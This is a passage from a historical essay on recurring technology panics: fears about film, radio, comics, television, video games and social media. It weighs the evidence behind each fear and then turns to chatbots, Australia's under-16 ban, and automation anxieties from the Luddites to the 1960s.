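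Engineers later added locks that stop a lift from moving while a door is open, and a national safety code followed in 1921. Dickinson gives no casualty figures, so his account can't show that the early laws went too far. People in the United States now take billions of lift rides a year, and lifts there kill about thirty people a year, many of them workers who install or repair lifts.

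## Fears of comics, radio, television and video games

In the twentieth century, doctors and psychologists began to measure what new media did to children. Critics of each medium, from film to video games, could cite a study that seemed to support them, whereas earlier critics of novels had no experiments to cite. Some of the studies have held up much better than others.

### Film

By 1930 American children were going to the cinema about once a week. *Minds Made by the Movies*, a magazine article from 1933, reported a count of about 35,000 young people in which boys averaged 57 shows a year and girls 46. It complained that films gave young people a distorted picture of life, since only 15 percent of the adult characters were married, compared with 60 percent of real adults.

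William Short, a minister who wanted a national policy on films, persuaded a charity called the Payne Fund to pay for research. Between 1929 and 1933 psychologists and sociologists at several universities carried out about a dozen studies. In one, children who often went to the cinema did worse at school than others, and teachers rated them as less cooperative. But the children already had different habits, so the researchers couldn't tell whether films caused the bad behaviour or troublesome children simply saw more films. The sociologist Herbert Blumer collected more than 1,800 accounts from students and young workers, and concluded that children who imitated film characters soon stopped. The journalist Henry James Forman stressed the worst findings in *Our Movie Made Children* (1933), a popular summary of the research.

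The Payne Fund also paid for some experiments. For *Motion Pictures and the Social Attitudes of Children*, Peterson and Thurstone measured how 133 schoolchildren in Genoa, Illinois, felt about Germans, and twelve days later showed them *Four Sons*, a film about a sympathetic German family. The children liked Germans better afterwards. In another Illinois town, the researchers showed 434 pupils *The Birth of a Nation*, which glorifies the Ku Klux Klan. The pupils' average attitude to black people fell from 7.41 to 5.93 on an eleven-point scale, and five months later it had recovered only to 6.51.

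The change was large and lasting for one film, and it had little to do with the crime and kissing that most critics complained about. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People had been trying to stop cinemas from showing *The Birth of a Nation* since 1915, and the experiment suggests that the organization was right to worry.

Parents were also right that films frighten children. *Sociology of film* (1946) reports that 93 percent of the 237 younger schoolchildren Blumer questioned said a film had frightened them, and 61 percent of 458 high school pupils described similar experiences. In a later study covered by the University Record (1999), 52 percent of participants recalled that a frightening film or programme had disturbed their sleep, eating or other habits, and about 26 percent said they still felt some anxiety. These memories may be unreliable, but the finding agrees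 with Blumer's.

### Radio

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) reports that Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million in 1940. Parents could keep a child away from the cinema, but the radio was in the living room. In 1935 the director of the Child Study Association of America wrote that "no locks will keep this intruder out". Mothers in Scarsdale, a New York suburb, told educators that children's programmes "shatter nerves, stimulate emotions of horror, and teach bad grammar", according to *Time*, but their children voted for the thrillers.

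Time's *Measured Thrills* describes a doctoral thesis by John DeBoer, who questioned 738 schoolchildren about radio and used a modified lie detector to record the breathing, pulse and blood pressure of 148 of them. He found that children often had violent physical reactions to the programmes. But a child's pulse also speeds up on a swing, so the measurements showed that the children were excited, but not whether the excitement harmed them.

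The American paediatrician Mary Preston studied 200 children (120 boys and 80 girls) aged 6 to 16 for *Children's Reactions to Movie Horrors and Radio Crime* (1941). Each child answered an "emotional inventory", a set of questions meant to detect maladjustment, and a parent supplied a history. Preston concluded that more than half of the children were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas, which many of them consumed "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". The children who consumed more were more nervous and fearful, and slept and ate worse.

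Preston wrote that she began the study because children's terror had startled her, so she was hardly a neutral observer. A nervous child might seek out thrillers, or might have anxious parents who remembered every nightmare. She defined addiction as a habit that was very hard to give up, a definition that also fits many childhood enthusiasms.

People stopped worrying about radio once television arrived, so nobody needed to refute Preston. The Otago Daily Times' *Thrillers Ruin Children's Teeth* (1950) reports one of the odder late complaints, a Melbourne dentist's theory that exciting radio serials damaged children's teeth by jangling their nerves. *Chills and thrills*, Dennis's history of the controversy, finds that critics later asked many of the same questions about television. Orben argues that researchers also start over with each new medium.

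#### *The War of the Worlds*

On 30 October 1938 the American network CBS broadcast Orson Welles's version of *The War of the Worlds*, which told of a Martian invasion partly through fake news bulletins. The next day's newspapers reported terror across the country, and the broadcast became the standard example of radio's power over crowds.

The night Orson Welles's radio play "The War of the Worlds" aired in 1938, a ratings service telephoned 5,000 households, and only about 2 percent said they had it on. The historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argue that newspapers, which had been losing advertising to radio, seized on a few reports of panic to show that their rival was irresponsible.

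In 1940 the psychologist Hadley Cantril gave academic support to the story that the radio play The War of the Worlds had caused a mass panic. He estimated that six million people had heard the play and that it had frightened more than a million. But he relied on a survey done weeks later, after newspapers had reported the panic. He also interviewed 135 people in depth, most of whom he had chosen because the play had upset them. Some listeners did ring the police or leave home, but there is no good evidence of mass flight, and nobody has confirmed any deaths.

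### Comics

In the early 1950s more than 90 percent of American children read comics. *Comic book readers at the center of Fredric Wertham's lies* (Tilley, 2019) puts sales at nearly 100 million copies a month in 1953. Publishers had begun making comics with more crime, sex and violence for men returning from the war, and no rating system kept these comics away from children.

Fredric Wertham, a German-born psychiatrist, treated delinquent children in New York and helped found a low-cost clinic in Harlem. He began campaigning against comics in 1947 and became the best-known campaigner against them. In *Seduction of the Innocent*, Wertham (1954) argued that crime comics damaged children's morals, minds and bodies, and he defined crime comics so broadly that the term covered almost every comic. The blurb described the book as "thoroughly documented by facts and cases", but it had no citations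 or bibliography.

Carol Tilley, who teaches librarianship at the University of Illinois, went to the Library of Congress in 2010 to look for letters from librarians in Wertham's papers. She wrote in Boing Boing (2013) that by the end of her first day she had noticed that his sources did not match his book. Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW! Library prof bops doc who K.O.'d comic book industry* summarises the findings she published in 2012. Wertham had attributed the words of Carlisle, a 15-year-old, to what appear to be five different boys. He left out Carlisle's remark that he had learned about robbery from films. He blamed comics for the truancy of Dorothy, a 13-year-old, without mentioning that she had a reading disability, belonged to a gang and had run away from home, or that he had never met her.

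In another case Tilley later described, Wertham wrote that an 11-year-old had shot at a policeman with an air gun and learned contempt for the law from comics. The boy was 12, and another boy had fired the gun. The 12-year-old's favourite character was Captain Marvel, because Captain Marvel fought criminals. SF Encyclopedia's *Wertham, Fredric* quotes Tilley's conclusion that Wertham "manipulated, overstated, compromised, and fabricated evidence".

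Tilley's discovery shows that the best-known evidence against comics was unreliable, but it doesn't prove that comics were harmless. She also found that some of Wertham's evidence was sound. He was right to attack the racist caricatures in jungle comics, and his testimony about the harm that segregation did to children helped to win a school desegregation case in Delaware.

Some defenders of comics had financial ties to the industry. Josette Frank of the Child Study Association reassured parents in a pamphlet, Frank (1949), that families would probably learn to use the new media as they had learned to use books. She was also a paid adviser to a comics publisher, and in 1954 a senator attacked the association for such ties. According to University of Minnesota Libraries, the association became stricter about "bad comics" as the controversy grew.

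Senators held televised hearings on comics that spring, and the publishers responded by adopting their own code, which banned most horror and required criminals to lose. CBLDF's *Researcher Proves Wertham Fabricated Evidence Against Comics* (2013), from a group that defends comics against censorship, says the code all but destroyed horror, crime and adventure comics. The number of titles fell by more than half within two years, but television was also taking readers. In 1951, the stepmother of one of Wertham's patients had said the girl was reading fewer comics because the family now had a television.

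Crime comics largely disappeared from American newsstands under the Comics Code, but juvenile court cases kept rising through the 1950s. This is weak evidence against Wertham's theory that comics contributed to delinquency, because many other things were changing. The last publishers abandoned the code in 2011.

### Television

The first large study of children and television was *Television and the Child*, published in Britain in 1958 by Hilde Himmelweit, A. N. Oppenheim and Pamela Vince. They compared about 900 children who had a television at home with the same number who did not, matching them by age, sex, intelligence and social class. In Norwich they also tested children before television reached the city and again a year later. The viewers were no more aggressive than the others, but they read less at first, and some programmes frightened them.

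Orben complains that American officials paid this evidence little attention. In 1969 a government task force on the media concluded that television violence was "one major contributory factor" in the country's violent behaviour. Her complaint is partly fair, but British children in the 1950s had watched mostly the BBC, so their behaviour was a poor guide to the effects of American programmes.

The same year, Senator John Pastore asked the Surgeon General, the government's chief public health officer, for a report on television like the 1964 report linking smoking to cancer. The government spent about a million dollars on new research. It also let broadcasters veto candidates for the committee, and they rejected seven, including Albert Bandura, whose experiments had shown children copying an adult who beat an inflatable doll.

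In January 1972 the Surgeon General's advisory committee on television reported tentative signs that television violence caused aggression, but only in some children who were already inclined to aggression, and only in some settings. The *New York Times* reported that television violence was not harmful to youth. Two months later the Surgeon General, Jesse Steinfeld, told senators that the evidence was strong enough to justify action.

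Much of the case against violent television rested on a study of children in upstate New York. Among 211 boys, those who had preferred violent programmes at about eight were more likely to have a reputation for aggression ten years later. The correlation was 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so early viewing preferences accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in the boys' reputations for aggression. The researchers found no such link among the girls.

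In 1982, Karen Hennigan and her colleagues compared crime rates in US cities that got television at different times because the government had stopped licensing new stations between 1948 and 1952. Violent crime did not consistently rise when television arrived, but theft did. They suggested that poorer viewers may have resented the wealth they saw on the screen, an effect few of television's critics had worried about.

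### Video games

In 1982 another Surgeon General, C. Everett Koop, said that video games might be harming children, then explained that this was his personal opinion and had no scientific evidence behind it. Writing on Freethink, Anslow cites the episode as an example of a failed alarm. Psychologists have since done hundreds of studies and still disagree about whether video games harm children.

In a typical experiment, students briefly play a violent or non-violent game and then get a chance to do something unpleasant to somebody else. A committee of the American Psychological Association's media psychology division (Division 46) lists hot sauce, ice water and bursts of white noise among the options. In the most popular version, players choose how loud a noise to inflict on an opponent, who usually doesn't exist. Przybylski and Weinstein (2019), in *Violent video game engagement is not associated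 with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, point out that researchers have used this task in more than 125 papers and scored it in more than 155 ways, so someone who tries enough scoring methods will eventually find one that gives a result.

Surveys don't use the noise machine, but they usually rely on young people to describe both their games and their own aggression. A teenager who exaggerates one may exaggerate the other. Across 37 such studies, with 29,113 participants, the average correlation between games and aggression was 0.21, which accounts for about 4 percent of the differences in aggression between people.

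The APA's position has softened over time. It first linked violent games to aggression in 2005. In 2015 an APA task force found a "consistent relation" between violent games and aggressive behaviour, but too little evidence about crime, according to the announcement reprinted in PsyPost's *Review confirms link between violent video games and aggression*. More than 230 scholars had asked the APA to stop issuing such statements, according to a KQED article by the psychologist Christopher Ferguson, a critic of the APA. He and two colleagues later re-analysed the task force's data in *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association's 2015 Task Force*. He also said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Violent Video Games and Aggression* that the evidence did not support the task force's conclusions.

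In 2020 the APA said that blaming violence on video games was "not scientifically sound" (GamesIndustry.biz, *APA reaffirms stance on video games and violent behaviour*). It still said there was a "small, reliable association" between games and outcomes such as yelling and pushing (Stevivor, *No link between violent behaviour and games, psychologists say*).

#### A preregistered test

To keep their own choices from affecting the result, Przybylski and Weinstein submitted their plan to a journal, which accepted it before they collected the data. They surveyed 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15 and asked a parent or other carer about each teenager's fights, bullying and other bad behaviour. They used official age ratings to decide which games counted as violent. About two-thirds of the boys and half of the girls had played a violent game in the past month.

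After adjusting for the teenagers' sex and self-reported aggressive temperament, the researchers found a correlation of 0.01 (95 percent confidence interval −0.08 to 0.10). If violent games had given some teenagers an aggressive temperament, adjusting for temperament would hide part of the effect. But the correlation before any adjustment was only 0.08, still well below 0.21. The researchers also found a correlation of 0.25 between aggression and agreeing that "I spend a lot of time playing video games", and admitted that without a fixed plan they might have based a paper on it.

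The survey covered a single moment, so it could not show whether games change children over several years. Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play*, combined 28 studies that followed about 21,000 young people and found an average correlation of about 0.06 between violent game play and later aggression. In 2018 Anna Prescott and her colleagues combined 24 such studies and found an effect of about 0.08 after allowing for other influences. The two figures are almost the same, but Prescott's team took their result as evidence that violent games increase physical aggression, while Drummond's team thought the effect was too small to matter and probably a product of weak methods.

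Several researchers think the question is still open. Olejarnik and Romano's *Is playing violent video games a risk factor for aggressive behaviour?* (2023) found that a preference for violent games predicted aggression in a small sample of 166 players. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why We Need to Return to the Question of the Effects* (2024) calls the APA's 2020 statement reasonable when read carefully, but warns that such statements can muddle public understanding. In a 2019 experiment, children who had played a violent game for 20 minutes were more likely to handle a real gun dangerously when they found one. Przybylski said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on violent video games and behaviour* that people should treat that study with "high skepticism".

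#### The Supreme Court

In 2005 California passed a law that would have fined shops up to $1,000 for selling or renting violent video games to minors. The Supreme Court struck it down in 2011 by seven votes to two, in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that games are protected speech, so California had to prove that they cause harm, and showing a correlation was not enough. The state's expert had conceded that the effects he measured were about as large as those of Bugs Bunny cartoons.

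Scalia also argued from past panics, recalling earlier campaigns against dime novels, films, radio dramas and comics. Justice Samuel Alito voted with him but thought that judges should not assume a new technology is essentially the same as an old one, since its effects on society may become clear only with time.

### Propaganda

Radio did do great harm in Nazi Germany, though it was very different from the harm the Scarsdale mothers feared. In 2015 the economist Maja Adena and her colleagues compared German districts with good and poor radio reception. While the Weimar government controlled political broadcasts, the Nazis gained fewer votes where reception was good. Within weeks of Hitler becoming chancellor in January 1933, radio was helping them. Broadcasts also encouraged people to denounce Jews to the authorities, most strongly in places with a long history of antisemitism. In places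 without that history, the propaganda could backfire.

In Rwanda, the radio station RTLM mixed pop music with abuse of the Tutsi minority. During the genocide of 1994, in which at least half a million people died, it urged listeners to kill and sometimes named people to hunt down. Because Rwanda is hilly, some villages could receive the signal while others nearby could not. In 2014, the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott used this difference to estimate that the broadcasts led roughly 51,000 people to take part in the violence, about 10 percent of all perpetrators.

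Other researchers dispute the size of that effect. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed convicted killers, most of whom said they joined because of pressure from officials and neighbours, and Gordon Danning has questioned the data on radio reception. But even if the broadcasts drew in a much smaller share of the killers, that would still be thousands of people. An international court convicted two of the station's founders.

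Parents asked what a radio thriller did to a child in one evening, and most tests found little effect apart from fright. Governments' use of radio to tell millions of people whom to hate was more dangerous. Some people saw this at the time, including the American scholars who founded the Institute for Propaganda Analysis in 1937 to teach the public how to recognise propaganda. A count of past alarms would have to include radio at least twice, once for thrillers and once for propaganda.

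## The cycle of technology panics, and social media as its latest turn

Psychologists asked whether radio was addictive, and later asked the same about comics, television, video games and social media. In a 2020 paper, Amy Orben tried to explain why they kept repeating the question. She compared psychologists to Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to push a boulder up a hill forever, only for it to roll back down each time. She divided the cycle into four stages: panic creation, political outsourcing, wheel reinvention, and a last stage in which research makes no progress and a new panic begins.

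### The Sisyphean cycle

A panic starts when children spend a lot of time with something new and adults connect it with a change that already worries them, such as youth crime in the 1950s or teenage depression now. Orben thinks this connection is easy to make because of technological determinism, the belief that technology is the main cause of change in a society and that people can do little to steer it. In one survey she cites, 53 percent of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that nobody can stop. Determinists tend to expect a device to affect every child in the same way, and they can tell sceptics that the real effects will take years to appear.

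Orben credits Sidonie Gruenberg, the director of the Child Study Association, with noticing the pattern in a 1935 article on radio. Gruenberg wrote that within recent memory films, cars, telephones, sensational newspapers, comic strips and cheap paperbacks had each found parents "unprepared, frightened, resentful, and helpless". Worry about radio continued, and Preston's study of children hooked on thrillers came out six years later.

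In the outsourcing stage, politicians win attention by defending children against an industry, and avoid harder subjects such as poverty and schools. Orben gives a poor example in Senator Estes Kefauver, who took part in the 1950s investigations of comics and television and ran for president. He was already famous for his hearings on organised crime and had first run in 1952. But her wider point is sound. Politicians seldom know what to do about a new medium, so they pay scientists to find out, as the American government did with television in 1969. The scientists gain funding and prestige.

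Research then starts over, which Orben blames on a lack of theory. Psychologists take up each technology because the public is worried about it, and they have no shared account of what radio and TikTok have in common, so they can't use findings about the old medium to predict the effects of the new one. They begin by asking whether the technology harms children in general. Later they ask which children are harmed and by which content, and eventually whether unhappy children seek out the technology rather than being made unhappy by it. In 1951 the psychologist May Seagoe was already complaining that researchers went through the same stages each time.

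By the time researchers have useful answers, the technology is hard to change. Orben takes this point from the British scholar David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that people can control a technology easily only while it is new, when they don't yet know what it will do. Then another technology arrives, and the public, politicians and funders turn their attention to it.

Orben's model explains why concern keeps returning and why the evidence comes late, but it can't tell us whether a particular concern is justified, and Orben doesn't claim that it can. If radio thrillers really had damaged children, senators would still have wanted headlines and psychologists would still have lacked a theory. She thinks somebody will eventually invent a seriously harmful technology, and she wants researchers to be able to recognise it. Because she built the model from media that children use in their free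 time, it is less useful for understanding fears about jobs or extinction.

### A similar cycle with a different lesson

Grady and Castro describe a similar cycle in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, published in May 2023 by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation. In their account, fear is low while only inventors and experts know about a technology. Campaigners, threatened businesses and journalists then spread alarm, and politicians repeat it. Eventually the public tries the technology and likes it, and the campaigners move on to something else. Grady and Castro placed generative AI, which produces text, images and music on request, in the phase of rising panic, and advised policymakers to pause new laws aimed at it until the hysteria had passed.

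Grady and Castro think fear declines because people discover that the alarm was exaggerated, while Orben thinks people usually turn to a newer worry and leave the old question unanswered. If she is right, the end of a panic isn't evidence that the fear was unfounded.

Grady and Castro's examples fit their account badly. They treat the American musicians' union's 1942 strike against making records as the end of a needless panic about jobs. But the union went back to work in return for royalties, and thousands of cinema musicians had already lost their jobs when films gained sound in the late 1920s. Grady and Castro also say that policymakers were unlikely to do much to restrict the printing press, the phonograph or film. But the English Crown and the Catholic Church controlled printing for generations, and several American states censored films, with the Supreme Court's approval from 1915.

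Orben's advice on regulation is nearly the opposite of theirs. By the time everyone is calm, the technology may be too entrenched to change. She suggested that panels of experts, which she called science courts, could recommend policies before the evidence was complete, while other researchers monitored the results and corrected mistakes. She opposed requiring makers to prove every product harmless before selling it, because she thought this would hold back useful inventions.

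### The evidence on social media

In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the American social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that smartphones and social media had caused a collapse in young people's mental health. The share of American girls aged 12 to 17 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 12 percent in 2010 to about 29 percent in 2021. Haidt thinks phones took time away from sleep and from playing with friends, and that girls suffered most because they spent more time on apps that encouraged them to compare themselves with others. He emphasizes the timing, since teenagers' mental health also worsened in several other countries soon after they got smartphones.

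*The Case Against Social Media*, published in his newsletter After Babel, sets out more of the argument and lists seven lines of evidence. One is the testimony of parents, teachers and clinicians. In a 2025 Pew survey, 44 percent of parents named social media as the worst influence on teenagers' mental health. Such testimony is among the weaker evidence, because the Scarsdale mothers were just as sure that radio was harmful.

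Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed Haidt's book in *Nature* in March 2024. She wrote that hundreds of researchers, including her, had looked for the large effects he described and mostly found none, or small and mixed ones. Studies that followed young people over time suggested that those who were already unhappy used the platforms more. She feared that blaming phones would distract people from causes such as violence, poverty and isolation. Haidt replied that his critics had offered no other explanation for why mental health worsened in several countries at once.

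Much of the dispute goes back to a 2019 paper by Orben and Andrew Przybylski, the psychologist who later ran the preregistered study of violent games. They used three surveys covering about 355,000 adolescents in Britain and the United States, and analyzed the data in thousands of defensible ways so that no single choice could decide the result. Using digital technology was associated with slightly lower well-being, but it accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being between adolescents. Eating potatoes was almost as strongly associated with lower well-being. The surveys measured an association, and the true effect could be smaller or larger, but Future, an online magazine started by Andreessen's firm, took the result to mean that technology has "an insubstantial effect" on young people.

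Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge objected that the 2019 analysis mixed television and computer games with social media, and boys with girls. When they and their colleagues looked only at girls and social media, they found a correlation of about 0.2, which would account for 4 percent of the variation, ten times the 2019 figure. A year after her own study, Orben likewise told researchers to stop testing "digital-technology use" as a whole. But the reported link between violent games and aggression was also about 0.2, and it nearly disappeared in Przybylski's preregistered survey.

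In experiments, people who gave up social media felt slightly better on average. Hunt Allcott and his colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 American elections, and their well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations. Before the 2020 election, a team that included Allcott ran a six-week version with some 35,000 users of Facebook and Instagram. The improvements were smaller, at 0.06 for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram, though women under 25 who left Instagram gained about 0.11. All the participants were adults, so the results are only indirect evidence about 13-year-olds.

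An experiment like this can also miss an effect on a whole generation. A girl who quits Instagram for a month while her friends stay on it may feel left out, and she would not learn what her school would be like if nobody used it. In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky, Orben and colleagues (2025) warn that summaries of the evidence lean too heavily on small or null results from such trials. In Nature's *The fight to keep big tech in check*, Orben recalled telling worried parents in London that researchers could pinpoint some harms from social media but could not say it was the main reason for the decline in children's mental health. She felt she was "quite possibly the most disliked person in the room". Her summary still fits the evidence. The average effect of social media on well-being appears to be harmful but small, some young people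 are hurt much more than average, and Haidt's larger claim remains unproven.

### Bans and lawsuits

Politicians have acted before scientists agree. Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, began work on a state law after his wife read Haidt's book, and the national government soon took up the idea. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including TikTok, Instagram and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop Australians under 16 from holding accounts. Companies that fail to do so face fines, but children and parents do not.

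Companies removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts within days, but many children stayed on the platforms. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports on a *British Medical Journal* study of 408 adolescents by researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia. Three months after the law took effect, more than 85 percent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms. Between 15 and 19 percent said they had used a fake account.

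The Australian regulator, eSafety, is following more than 4,000 children and their families for two years. Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia's Social Media Ban* reports its first figures. In three months, the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent, while the share using social media at all fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent. About half of the children who kept their accounts said no platform had ever asked them to prove their age. *Ten Months Logged Out?* (2026), in the church magazine Insights, adds that daily use of messaging apps rose from 40.5 to 52.3 percent and that more parents were unaware their children had been on social media.

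These results measure social media use, and nobody yet knows whether the ban has improved anyone's mental health. Louise Holly, a health policy researcher at the University of Geneva, told Internazionale's *I divieti contro i social media funzionano?* (2026) that it was unrealistic to expect people to change their habits in three months. In September the Australian parliament strengthened enforcement. Opponents are also challenging the ban in the country's High Court, saying it violates the right to political communication. In November, according to Associated Press' *Australia argues in court that social media ban is needed* (2026), government lawyers told the judges that the ban was necessary to protect developing brains, but the research so far does not support a claim that strong.

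Other governments are following Australia anyway. In June 2026 the British government announced a social media ban for under-16s, which could begin in spring 2027, while France's top court blocked a ban for under-15s. The UK government acknowledges "significant evidence gaps" about children's lives online but says they are not a reason to avoid acting. In the University of Oxford's *Social media and AI chatbot limits for children* (2026), Oxford researcher Holly Bear called a blanket age ban "a stronger step than the current evidence can support" and welcomed a planned evaluation.

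In the United States the main pressure has come from lawsuits. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of Instagram and YouTube, according to Politics and Rights Review's *Social Media Ban* (2026). The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, said the platforms had contributed to her depression as a child. Under cross-examination she also described neglect and bullying by her family, as The Standard's *Jurors mull evidence in social media addiction trial* reported, so the jurors had to decide whether the companies were a "substantial factor" in causing her harm. The verdict concerns one person, so it can't establish how social media affects teenagers in general.

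The lawsuits uncovered evidence that earlier critics of comics or radio rarely had. Wolstenholme (2026), in *Scrolling Through the Evidence*, describes internal Meta documents that set a goal of raising daily time on Instagram to 46 minutes. According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely as older users to keep coming back to Meta's apps. The documents show what the company wanted and knew, but they don't measure harm. In August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years to settle a case brought by most American states. Techdirt, a blog that opposes such restrictions, puts the sum at $17 billion and objects that adults as well as teenagers will now have to submit to age checks.

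Orben's model fits the origins of this panic and the slow progress of the research. It fits the politics less well, because governments legislated first and then asked scientists to evaluate the results, which is closer to what she recommended than to what she described. Worry about social media has also continued since the arrival of AI. The Daily Beast's opinion piece *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023) claimed that AI had quickly eclipsed that worry, but the strictest laws and largest settlements came two to three years later.

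### Chatbots and companions

Concern about chatbots has grown alongside concern about social media. CyberSafeKids, an Irish charity, found that the share of 8- to 12-year-olds using AI chatbots rose from 5 percent in 2024 to 55 percent in 2026. In *Children are turning to AI for advice* (The Irish Times, 2026), the charity called chatbots a potentially bigger concern than social media. Parents have also sued AI companies over the deaths of their children. In *We Need a New Kind of Research for the AI Generation* (2025), Betsy Masiello, who advises AI companies, wrote that the industry faces the same policy problems as social media on an "accelerated timeline."

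American politicians have again acted ahead of the research. State legislators introduced about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and governors signed 16 of them, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026). The British government plans a minimum age of 18 for chatbots that play the part of a romantic partner. The Oxford researcher Madeline Reinecke thinks this misses most of the problem. The young people she works with consider romance with AI an unlikely danger, and worry more about relying on chatbots for emotional support, trusting answers that only sound expert, and losing skills. The age limit may still be worth having, because rare harms can be severe, but it looks like a response to adults' fears.

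Some researchers are trying to apply the lessons of social media research to AI. Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From social media to artificial intelligence*, list recurring faults in that research so that those who study children and AI can avoid them. Przybylski, a co-author, warned that without such lessons "in ten years we could be back to square one" (University of Oxford (2025)). *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) likewise draws on Allcott's experiments. This is a modest improvement on the 1950s, but the evidence still arrives late. Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State University, is only now recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for an 18-month study of how digital technology affects their relationships (ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026)). Many of the chatbots they use this year will have changed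 before she can publish the results.

Orben now blames technology companies more than she did in 2020, when she wrote mainly about politicians and psychologists. In a 2025 *Science* paper, summarised by the University of Cambridge, she and the computer scientist Nathan Matias described a different cycle. Companies spend too little on safety research and withhold their data, so independent scientists can't produce strong evidence in time. Governments then lack grounds to regulate, and the companies have no reason to spend more on safety research. Orben and Matias want to lower the amount of evidence needed before researchers test a safeguard, and to lower it further when a company obstructs them. They also propose public registries where people can report harms.

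The history of comics suggests a problem with the registries. If one had existed in 1954, parents would have filled it with reports about crime comics, and Wertham would have quoted them. Orben and Matias guard against this by proposing that weak evidence lead to a trial rather than straight to a ban. A trial could have compared towns that restricted comics with towns that didn't, but nobody made that comparison before the publishers adopted their code.

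## Fears of automation, computers and robots

Fears of automation and computers are a closer precedent for fears about AI than parents' worries about what children would hear in radio serials or see on Instagram, because they concern machines that do human work or escape human direction. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) described three such fears. Columnists expected computers to cause intolerable unemployment. Other people thought computers would become so intelligent that most humans would be left in a humiliating position. Others worried that people would hand over moral and social decisions because a computer's answers looked so neat. Economists have two centuries of evidence about machines and work but very little about machines that outwit people, so the two histories need to be considered separately.

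### The Luddites

The Luddites were textile workers in the English Midlands and north who broke machines between 1811 and 1817 in the name of a fictional General Ludd. They worked at night, usually in bands of fewer than a dozen. Transformer reports that there were never more than a few thousand active Luddites in an industry that employed up to a million people. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813, three of them for murdering a mill owner.

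Few Luddites feared machines as such. The Nottinghamshire knitters smashed stocking frames, which their trade had used for two centuries. They objected to employers who used the frames to make shoddy stockings and hired workers who had not served an apprenticeship. Historical Blindness adds that many of these craftsmen had set their own hours in small workshops and resented having to tend a large machine.

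The croppers of Yorkshire, who trimmed woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, faced machines that could replace them. In 1817 they told Parliament that of 3,378 croppers, 1,170 had no work and 1,445 had only some. They were asking for help, so they had reason to choose the worst figures, but their trade disappeared within a generation.

Wages also fell. A handloom weaver in Bolton earned roughly 25 shillings a week in 1805 and about 9 shillings by 1820. At first, this was mainly because war had disrupted trade and too many people had taken up weaving, which was easy to learn. Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813, compared with more than 200,000 handloom weavers. But by 1833 there were about 100,000 power looms, and by 1850 fewer than 50,000 people still wove cotton by hand.

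The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. He called this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. Historians dispute the exact figures because these depend on estimates of what workers paid for food and rent. After 1840 wages grew faster than output per worker, but a Luddite who was 25 in 1812 would have been over 50 by then. The croppers were right about their own trade and most of their working lives, and the use of "Luddite" to mean someone foolishly mistaken about technology reflects the long run.

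### From Keynes to the "Triple Revolution"

The economist John Maynard Keynes popularised the phrase "technological unemployment" in a 1930 essay, *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. He meant unemployment that arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He called the problem temporary, though writers often list him among the alarmists. He predicted that within a hundred years living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher and people would need to work only about 15 hours a week. He was roughly right about living standards, but people still work far more hours than he predicted.

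Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, was more alarmed. In *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), he warned the leader of the American car workers about the social consequences of automatic machinery. He estimated that the new tools would take "10 or 20 years to come into their own", according to a press report reposted by Afflictor. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he expected an "abrupt and final cessation" of demand for purely repetitive factory work.

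That forecast failed. American factories employed about 14 million people in 1950 and more than 19 million in 1979. Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had argued with Wiener about thinking machines, later explained that Wiener, like most people in the early 1950s, had underestimated how hard it was to connect a computer to the physical world (Samuel, 1981). Even the most menial factory job depends on vision, which engineers did not know how to reproduce.

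The alarm about jobs returned when American unemployment reached about 7 percent in 1961. The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* describes the middle of the century as the last time before its own day that technology seemed to threaten American jobs on a comparable scale. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about automation, nuclear weapons and civil rights. Modern Age counted 34 signers, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, and reported that more than 500 newspapers and magazines covered the memorandum. The signers thought that computers and automatic machines would soon produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labour. They believed people could then no longer rely on wages for income, so they wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income.

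Burck dismissed the committee as an "offbeat" group and expected the computer to keep the American economy growing. The free-market economist Murray Rothbard had already cited past panics to argue against such fears, in an essay reproduced as the Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government*. He called technological unemployment a spectre that had kept returning since the Industrial Revolution, however often economists refuted it.

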